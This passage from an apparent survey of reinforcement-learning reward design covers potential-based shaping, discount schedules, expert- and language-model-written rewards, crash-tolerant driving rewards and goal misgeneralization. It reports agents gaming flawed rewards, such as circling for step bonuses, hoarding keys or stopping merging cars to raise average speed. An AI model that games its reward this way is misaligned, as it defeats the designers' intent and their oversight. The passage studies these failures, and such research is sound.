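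The cap requires a known factor β such that a state's true value is never more than β times the guess. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 8, and another action earns nothing now and leads to a state with a guess of 3. With β = 2, that action is worth at most 6, so the agent can soon stop trying it and stop exploring the states it can reach only that way. If the guess is 5, the action could be worth up to 10, so the agent has to explore it further. If the guesses were accurate enough for β to be 1.2, the cap would be 6 and the agent could rule the action out.

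Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning. Its main term grows with √(ST), where T is the number of episodes and S is the number of states that the guess could not rule out. Averaged over episodes, this term scales as √(S/T), so ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reduce it to a given level. Another term grows only logarithmically with T, but it is large if good and bad actions are hard to tell apart.

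In maze simulations, the method helped much more when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal on one side, than when there was only one way to go. Inaccurate guesses slowed learning considerably in corridors, where few paths lead to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid unless they were very far off. The researchers made the guesses by randomly rescaling the true optimal values. Real designers do not have these values, so the simulations show how much good guesses help but not how easy they are to obtain.

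In this method, the bonus for taking an action in a state shrinks as the agent repeats that action there, rather than on a fixed schedule. The cap remains, and if β is too small, the cap could keep the agent from finding the best route. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested an algorithm that learns β during training. It did about as well as one that was given β, except when the guesses were less accurate.

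Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, ask why reinforcement learning needs much less data in some environments than in others. They computed every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest expected return if all later actions were random. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

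They generalize this property into the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it judges the states at the end of the search by random play. In most of the environments, the effective horizon was much shorter than the episode. It predicted how much data PPO needed better than earlier bounds did, and it also predicted the effects of shaping rewards.

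Correct potential-based shaping changes the returns of all complete episodes by the same amount, so it does not shorten the search for reward if the agent compares complete episodes. Shaping can shorten the search if the agent also uses a shorter horizon. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case result implies that an agent may need about 524,000 episodes for an even chance of finding that sequence. If the potential rises with each correct action, an agent that considers only the immediate shaped reward needs at most 40 tries, two at each step. But the designer has to know enough about the task to construct that potential.

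### Raising the discount factor during training

Jiang and colleagues found that the best discount factor increases with the amount of data. This is a reason to start with a low discount factor and raise it when an agent collects data as it learns. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies this strategy to Atari video games.

A later Atari algorithm, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), also raises the discount factor during training. After about two hours of play per game, it scored above the human reference in 12 of 26 games, compared with 9 for SR-SPR, a similar algorithm, and 14 for EfficientZero. Its results varied widely between games. It scored 371 in Breakout, against a human score of 31, but only 1,173 in Alien, against 7,128. The algorithms differ in several ways, so these totals do not measure how much the rising discount factor contributed.

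*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2 that OpenAI trained with shaped rewards and a rising discount factor. According to Cheng and colleagues, its games lasted 20,000 steps on average. A win 20,000 steps away keeps about two billionths of its weight at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 14% at 0.9999. An agent with a short horizon therefore needs rewards for intermediate progress in such a game, and as the horizon grows, winning itself can guide more of its decisions. OpenAI Five shows that a very large system can use both techniques, but not that either schedule was necessary.

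### Fading out shaping rewards

The simplest way to withdraw shaping is to multiply it by a weight that falls to zero. With potential-based shaping, Bahrpeyma points out, the weight has to be part of the potential. If it falls from w to w′ during a step, the correct shaping reward is

γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s).

Multiplying the original shaping reward by w instead adds an extra reward of γ(w − w′)Φ(s′) for reaching high-potential states. This error is often tiny. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps and the potential never exceeds 20, the extra reward is at most 0.00002 per step. If the weight changes only between episodes, there is no error, because wΦ is then a fixed potential within each episode.

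Withdrawing a bonus that is not potential-based requires more care. In the corridor with a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, stepping back and forth is optimal at γ = 0.99 until the bonus falls below about 0.21. If the bonus is reduced linearly to zero, this wrong behaviour remains optimal under the training objective for almost four-fifths of the schedule.

Running the two schedules at the same time avoids this problem. If the discount factor rises evenly from 0.9 to 0.99 while the bonus falls evenly from 1 to 0, finishing remains optimal. If the designer uses the same start and end values but raises the discount factor first and fades the bonus afterwards, stepping back and forth becomes optimal when the discount factor passes about 0.956.

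A fixed schedule also requires the designer to guess how quickly the agent will learn. Bahrpeyma describes alternatives that respond to the agent's progress. In one, a teacher program adjusts the weights of the auxiliary rewards as the agent becomes more capable. This method outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and on a physical off-road vehicle. In another, the designer's beliefs about rewards serve as a prior, which loses influence as the agent gathers evidence.

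To test whether such changes during training help, Bahrpeyma recommends comparing an adaptive method with three baselines: no shaping, the best fixed potential, and a version whose shaping stops adapting. Without these comparisons, a gain that came only from the information in the shaping reward could be wrongly attributed to the way the reward changes.

### Habits that outlast the bias

Once the designer withdraws both changes, the agent is trained on the task objective again, but it may have stopped trying the behaviour that is now optimal. Suppose the agent can take the reward of 2 at any step on the way to the 10, and taking it ends the episode. At a discount factor of 0.9, a trained agent takes the 2 whenever the 10 is 16 or more steps away, and otherwise continues to the 10.

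The designer now raises the discount factor to 0.99, which makes waiting optimal from the start. To discover this from new experience, the agent has to wait five times in a row against its habit. If it acts at random 10% of the time and waits in half of those cases, this happens in about one episode in 3 million. The habit could therefore last for the rest of training, although the objective no longer rewards it.

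An agent that has stored its early experience may escape more easily than one whose algorithm discards old data. While it still acted at random, it would have waited five times in a row in about one episode in 32. If it kept those episodes, along with some that reached the 10, it can recalculate their value with the new discount factor. The method of Cheng and colleagues allows this because it saves the original transitions and changes the rewards only when the agent trains on them.

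Some methods also have theoretical guarantees. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues in which advice influences the agent's choice of actions but leaves its rewards unchanged, and this influence gradually falls to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading. Behboudian and colleagues developed it after showing that an earlier way of turning arbitrary advice into a potential could change the optimal policy, contrary to its designers' claim.

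The experiments of Cheng and colleagues give only indirect evidence on whether an agent that has already learned the wrong policy would abandon it. In the row of ten states, a bad heuristic does no lasting harm once λ is close to 1, but this result only compares the optimal policies for different values of λ. The Swimmer result is more relevant, because those agents may have settled on a worse policy even though λ rose to 1. However, λ reached 1 only at the end of training, which left little time to recover, and the agents had begun by imitating policies of mixed quality.

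A more direct test would withdraw the bias, continue training on the unchanged task, and compare the agents with others that never had the bias. If the difference disappeared, the habit was temporary. If it remained, the researcher could give the agents examples of the neglected behaviour to see whether they had merely stopped exploring it.

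## Shaped rewards written by experts: a grid-world study and published driving rewards

Potential-based shaping and fading bonuses start from a known task reward. In practice, designers often write a single reward function that mixes desired outcomes with hints about how to reach them. They train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until it behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then studied the effects of this process in a small environment with a known task reward.

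### The Hungry Thirsty grid

The Hungry Thirsty environment comes from a 2009 study by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent spends 200 steps in a 4×4 or 6×6 grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

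The true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not itself add to this count, but the agent has to drink to eat. Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. An agent with this reward earns nothing until it happens to drink, walk to the food and eat before it gets thirsty again. If b is higher than a, drinking raises the agent's reward, so it can learn to drink before it has ever eaten. Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward for a version without a time limit was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent slightly more when it is not thirsty.

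### Reward overfitting

A reward function that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another. Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. A reward function r₁ is overfitted to a context D₁ if some alternative r₂ does worse in D₁ but better across a wider range of contexts D:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

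where M is the average true metric of the trained agents. An overfitted policy fits accidents of its data, while an overfitted reward fits peculiarities of the algorithm and its settings.

The researchers looked for this effect by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values from −1 to 1. They removed reward functions under which the agent would obviously do best to keep drinking, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each function for 2,000 episodes, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and compared two learning rates. The score was the number of steps without hunger over all of training, so it measured learning speed as well as the final policy.

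Some reward functions worked at only one discount factor. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] avoided hunger on an average of about 24% of training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 3% with 0.99.

The researchers also ranked the functions in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They used 107 expert-written functions for the comparisons between algorithms.

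| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
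| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the better of two reward functions at a discount factor of 0.99 is also better at 0.8 in only about 54% of cases. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of the disagreement, since noisy scores lower the correlation even if the true rankings agree. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a million training steps. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 new runs, the gap narrowed but remained large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

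At a discount factor of 0.99, the best function was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the true metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step, so it includes no bonus for drinking. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimal policies. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the true metric. At a discount factor of 0.5, the best function was [−1, −1, 0, 1], which is not equivalent to the true metric.

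These results also matter for comparisons between training discount factors. If designers have tuned a benchmark's reward at a discount factor of 0.99, testing 0.95 on that benchmark may understate how well 0.95 would do with a reward tuned for it.

### Rewards written by 30 experts

Booth and colleagues next gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. The participants had used or researched reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were PhD students. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and the ten best received a bonus payment. Every available algorithm could learn from the true metric, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

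To check whether a reward function encoded the task, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for it, using the participant's discount factor. They then compared that policy's score on the true metric with that of a policy computed from the true metric with a discount factor of 0.99. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions passed. Only 47% also passed with them in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. Because the check used each participant's own discount factor, some failures may be due to a low discount factor and not to the reward alone.

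One participant's function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], passed with adjacent corners and failed with opposite ones. A rough calculation without discounting shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.5 per step. If it leaves for the food, it gains an extra 0.5 for most steps of eating, but loses 0.55 for each step it spends hungry and thirsty on the way back. In the 4×4 grid, adjacent corners can be 3 steps apart, and the agent reaches the food before getting thirsty 73% of the time. A trip then gains about 3.3 and loses about 1.6. When the corners are 9 steps apart, the agent arrives in time only 39% of the time. A trip then gains about 1.7 and loses about 3.7, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat.

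So the same reward is correct in one layout and wrong in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In a new environment, the agent should allow for several possible intentions and avoid risky actions. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach.

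The researchers also checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least with adjacent corners. They trained agents on every function these participants had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a submission as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier attempt beat it by at least 20,000 steps without hunger (2% of training). By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward. One participant had discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted another that scored 1,031.

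This criterion is easier to meet than the formal definition because it does not require the submitted function to have been better in the participant's own setup. Someone who tried four functions also had several chances to meet it. The 68% therefore shows that experts often discarded rewards that would have worked better in other setups, but not that tuning to one algorithm was always the reason.

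### Adding up ratings of states

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% described choosing rewards by ranking how good each state was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0), being both was worst (−1.0), and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so being only hungry earned 0.3 and being only thirsty earned −0.35. Each number seems sensible by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step, or about 60 over an episode.

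Booth and colleagues conclude that people judge single steps while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, offer a theory that fits this mistake. They study rewards that mix a state's immediate reward with its value, which includes the rewards expected later. Under the true metric, being at the water without thirst gives no immediate reward but has high value, because the agent can go on to eat. A person who rates that state as good may be describing its value correctly, but an agent that adds up such ratings counts the same future meal again at every step it spends at the water.

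The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. An agent that always moves on from the intermediate state then gets a total reward of 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

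If a designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. The best policy under this reward therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step in true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing reward and value leads to this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

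They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach highly rewarded states only rarely but can remain in a useful intermediate state. Hungry Thirsty has both features when the food is far from the water, which may be why more of the experts' rewards failed in that layout. The problem can also arise when an algorithm learns a reward from people's choices. If people look ahead when choosing between single steps, but the algorithm assumes they consider only immediate rewards, it will learn the value function, up to a constant, and treat it as the reward.

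A designer could state a goal instead of assigning numbers to states. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared the two methods among people without AI expertise. Participants strongly preferred goals but were just as capable of using rewards. This result only compares the two methods, so it does not conflict with the finding that experts often write bad rewards.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

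Hungry Thirsty has an exact metric, but there is no agreed formula for good driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) therefore test reward functions on pairs of drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. Each pair compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes receives 4 − 1 = 3, while a parked car receives 0. The reward function therefore ranks the crash above staying parked. The ranking would be correct only if the crash penalty were larger than 4.

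Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined 10 in detail with help from their authors. They could apply the test to nine, and seven of those nine reward functions ranked the crash above the alternative.

The optimal policy under these seven reward functions could still be a safe one, because a car that reached its destination safely would usually earn more than one that crashed or one that stayed parked. The wrong ranking matters when the agent cannot drive safely, for example because it has not yet learned to or because the weather is too bad. The agent then earns more by setting out than by staying parked, even if a crash is certain.

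Knox and colleagues also found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, keep their distance from other vehicles, overtake, or avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Designers who trained a car in a racing game reported that it did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

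The researchers examined eight of the 13 publications in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policies, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Most also measured success by something other than the return, which makes it hard to tell whether a collision was due to poor learning or to the reward itself.

### Kilometres per collision

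The two reward functions that passed the test could still tolerate too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a drive that reaches its destination and calculate the success probability p at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a drive. At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for each crash. Since a crash happens halfway along the route, the distance per collision is

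(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

For example, suppose a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, or five successful drives per crash. On a 10-kilometre route, driving would earn more on average than staying parked for any car that drove more than 55 kilometres per collision. Raising that threshold to 500,000 kilometres would require a crash penalty of about 500,000.

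One of the two reward functions that passed was for crossing an intersection. It gave a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. If we ignore the step penalty, driving has a higher expected reward than not driving as long as there are more than ten successful crossings per collision.

Knox and colleagues compared the results with estimated crash rates for American drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still be acceptable. The comparison is harsh on the racing game, which was not designed to meet real safety standards. The estimates are rough, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

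To the objection that a penalty of 500,000 would teach an untrained agent never to move, Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low collision weight and gradually raise it to its true value. In the second case, the low weight is a temporary form of shaping, and the task reward never changes. As with other biases that are later removed, the designer would still have to check that the agent had not kept bad habits.

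Large penalties can also lose their effect, because some algorithms limit every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1 and a designer specifies −1,000,000 for a crash and 1 for arriving, the agent receives −1 for the crash, so one arrival makes up for it.

### Misalignment by discounting

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe a poorly chosen evaluation discount factor as another way to misstate a task. A designer who sets it too low would, for example, rank a reward of 2 now above a reward of 10 later.

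Knox recommends converting a discount factor into time. Driving software often makes ten decisions per second. At that rate, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 2.2 seconds away has 10% of the weight of an immediate one. The same drop takes 23 seconds at 0.99 and almost four minutes at 0.999. At 0.99, an event one minute away therefore has almost no effect on the agent's decisions.

Discounting can make an adequate crash penalty too small. Suppose the penalty in the earlier example is 10 instead of 1. Without discounting, four stretches of progress followed by a crash are worth −6, so the reward function correctly ranks the parked car higher. With a discount factor below about 0.71 per stretch, the same drive has a positive return, because the penalty comes last and is discounted most. Knox and colleagues calculated all their returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers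 used it in training. Some of those agents may therefore have learned from an objective that discouraged crashes even less than the test suggests.

For tasks that end, Knox advises defining success without discounting. People do not seem to judge outcomes by exponential discounting, and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step, for instance, the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps taken. At a discount factor of 0.99, a trip of 1,000 steps would have a return of about −100 and a trip of 500 steps about −99.3, so taking twice as long would hardly change the return. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that nobody has shown a fixed discount factor to be a suitable model of human preferences in general. It proposes a more flexible discount that depends on the state and the action.

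Tasks that never end are harder, because an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite. But with discounting, if the agent cannot represent the optimal policy, there may be no best policy among those it can represent, because which one has the highest return may depend on the starting state. A designer could compare policies from a fixed starting state, but over a long run the agent may spend most of its time in states it reaches so late that their rewards barely count in the discounted return.

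### Whether to shape at all

Knox summarizes the case against shaping as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The standard textbooks by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto give nearly the same advice. Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial values instead of its reward. But Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto's book adds an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

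An agent may never learn from outcomes alone. As *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains, an agent that receives no reward has nothing to learn from and keeps acting at random until it happens to reach one. An agent acting at random reaches the reward soon enough in Hungry Thirsty, but in a task that requires a long sequence of correct actions, it may not do so within any realistic amount of training.

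Measuring outcomes is not straightforward either. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the fraction of its route it completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway would then score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Designers also have to weigh different outcomes against each other. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

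One can also search for a reward that is easy to learn from but keeps the desired policy optimal. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby and Zhou (2022) do this with an algorithm that makes good actions stand out from bad ones and allows a low discount factor. Q-learning learned faster from these rewards in their small environments. They found that a penalty for each step works better than a reward at the goal, and that rewards in every state help only if the designer chooses them carefully. However, the method requires the desired policy in advance, and Booth and colleagues question whether a reward that speeds up learning with one algorithm will also do so with others.

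Booth and colleagues, like Knox, suggest a compromise in which the designer writes two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed. The other contains the shaping, and the designer can tune it like any other setting of the algorithm. The two can also have different discount factors. During training, the designer plots the return from each. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping.

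Under this arrangement, an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards can still learn the wrong behaviour unless the shaping is potential-based or the designer withdraws it in time. But the designer can at least see the problem and compare algorithms fairly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses potential-based shaping for a similar reason. Its reward is deliberately flawed, and a shaping term that changed the optimal policy would add another flaw that the researchers could not separate from the first.

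### Rewards written by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as code from a description of each task, then trained PPO agents with them. Most of their tests used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby cells. In some versions of the experiment, the model could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

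| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The results support both sides of the dispute over shaping. In the larger DoorKey grid, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, it almost never succeeded without shaping. In the smaller version, it learned the task without shaping, and the model's first attempt at shaping made its performance worse. In LavaGap and FourRooms, every kind of shaping, including the rewards written by people, lowered the average success rate.

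One failed reward for the larger DoorKey grid gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". At their discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of such steps would be worth 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. At 0.9, the series would be worth only 0.2. As in the corridor, the same bonus could be harmless with a shorter horizon, although this would also make the distant goal harder to learn.

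The revision process checks for this kind of failure. If the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without completing the task. This automates the comparison of the two returns that Knox advises. But the warning can be wrong. In a small test with three runs per version, removing it raised the success rate in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

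The improvement from revision was partly due to better instructions. When revising, the model also received a general list of common mistakes, which it had not had on its first attempt. When the researchers removed the list and the warnings and gave the model only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% in the larger DoorKey grid and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings, it was 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the researchers provided the same list and a full description of the environment for both the first attempt and the revisions. They tested Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. The effect of revision varied, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

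Revising a reward based on an agent's training is still trial and error when a language model does it instead of an expert. Wang and colleagues tested the revised rewards only with PPO and do not claim that they would work with other algorithms. The rewards are also not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma does not attribute such a guarantee to Text2Reward either, an earlier system in which a language model writes and refines rewards. A designer who uses a language model therefore still needs a separate task reward to detect a flooded reward and to check whether the agent would have done better without shaping.

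## Goals learned in training and pursued in new environments

A designer can use a fixed task reward to check whether an agent does the task during training, but not to tell which goal the agent will pursue once the environment changes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on correct rewards with no shaping, and the agents still pursued the wrong goals in new levels. To determine whether a shaping reward caused a wrong goal, researchers therefore first need to know how often wrong goals appear without shaping.

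### A coin that was always at the end

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

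An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it slightly less often. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment and found a similarly small gap. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

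Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In a maze experiment, agents trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few levels that clearly contradict the wrong goal may therefore help more than small variations in every level.

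PPO trains two networks, one that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates values. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the network that chooses actions had learned to move right. This shows a risk of basing a shaping potential on learned value estimates, since here the potential would have been highest near the wall whether or not there was a coin.

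### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key is useful, and then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys are useless. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

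The researchers suggest that agents learned to value keys partly because they came across keys more often than they opened chests. These agents received no bonus for keys, so if an agent trained with such a bonus hoards keys in a new maze, the bonus may not be the cause.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced similar hoarding by shortening the training episodes. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

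Short episodes and a low discount factor both shorten the training horizon, but they are not equivalent. An agent with a low discount factor still experiences the later part of the episode and can learn from it, whereas the agent trained on 25-step episodes hardly ever experienced a world without monsters.

### Two ways for shaping to change the goal

Shaping can change which behaviour is optimal, as several of the expert-written rewards did. Even when it doesn't, it can affect which of several equally good policies the agent learns, and the difference may appear only in a new environment. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish incorrect feedback from underspecified feedback, which is consistent with more than one goal.

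Suppose a maze has six keys and three chests. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and the episode ends when it opens the last one. The table compares two ways of completing the maze, without discounting.

| Reward | Collect three keys | Collect all six keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chests only | 3 | 3 |
| Plus 0.5 for each key collected | 4.5 | 6 |
| Plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.5 for each key held | 3 | 3 |

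The simple bonus makes hoarding keys optimal. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the same bonus would have done no harm, because the agent should collect every key there anyway. The change in optimal behavior would not show until the numbers of keys and chests changed.

With the potential, the agent gains 0.5 when it picks up a key and loses that 0.5 when it uses the key. At the end of the episode, it loses 0.5 for every key it still holds. Hoarding therefore earns nothing extra, and with discounting, hoarding is worse than collecting three keys because it delays the chests. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds for any transition probabilities, so potential-based shaping cannot make hoarding optimal in any maze.

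However, potential-based shaping cannot prevent an agent from learning to hoard. A reward for chests alone is the special case where the potential is zero everywhere, and Langosco's agents hoarded keys with that reward. In their training mazes, an agent that wants every key and an agent that wants only useful keys would do the same things, so they would earn the same return under any reward, shaped or not. Which of the two the algorithm produces depends on other factors, such as which features the network learns most easily. It can also depend on which strategies the agent happens to try early in training, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates.

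Basing the potential on the intended goal does not solve this problem either. In CoinRun, a designer might set the potential to minus the distance to the coin. As long as the coin is at the end of every level, this equals minus the distance to the end. The agent receives only the number, so it cannot tell which distance the designer meant. The shaping may even help the habit of moving right to form sooner. If some training levels had the coin elsewhere, the two potentials would differ, and the coin-based one would guide the agent to the coin at every step.

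### When agents become able to find the wrong optimum

Changing which behavior is optimal affects what an agent does only if the agent can find the new optimum. The bicycle agent, for example, circled near its starting point, although circling near the goal would have earned more reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks of different sizes, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

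With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of the five, it fell suddenly once agents reached a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition. In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway. The true reward favoured short journey times, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small networks merged the cars and slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars before they could merge. This raised the average speed, since most vehicles were already on the highway, but it made the average journey take much longer because the stopped cars never completed theirs.

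Most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, so a strong correlation does not guarantee good performance on the true reward. More capable agents did not always do worse, though. In Riverraid, one flawed reward encouraged agents to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints.

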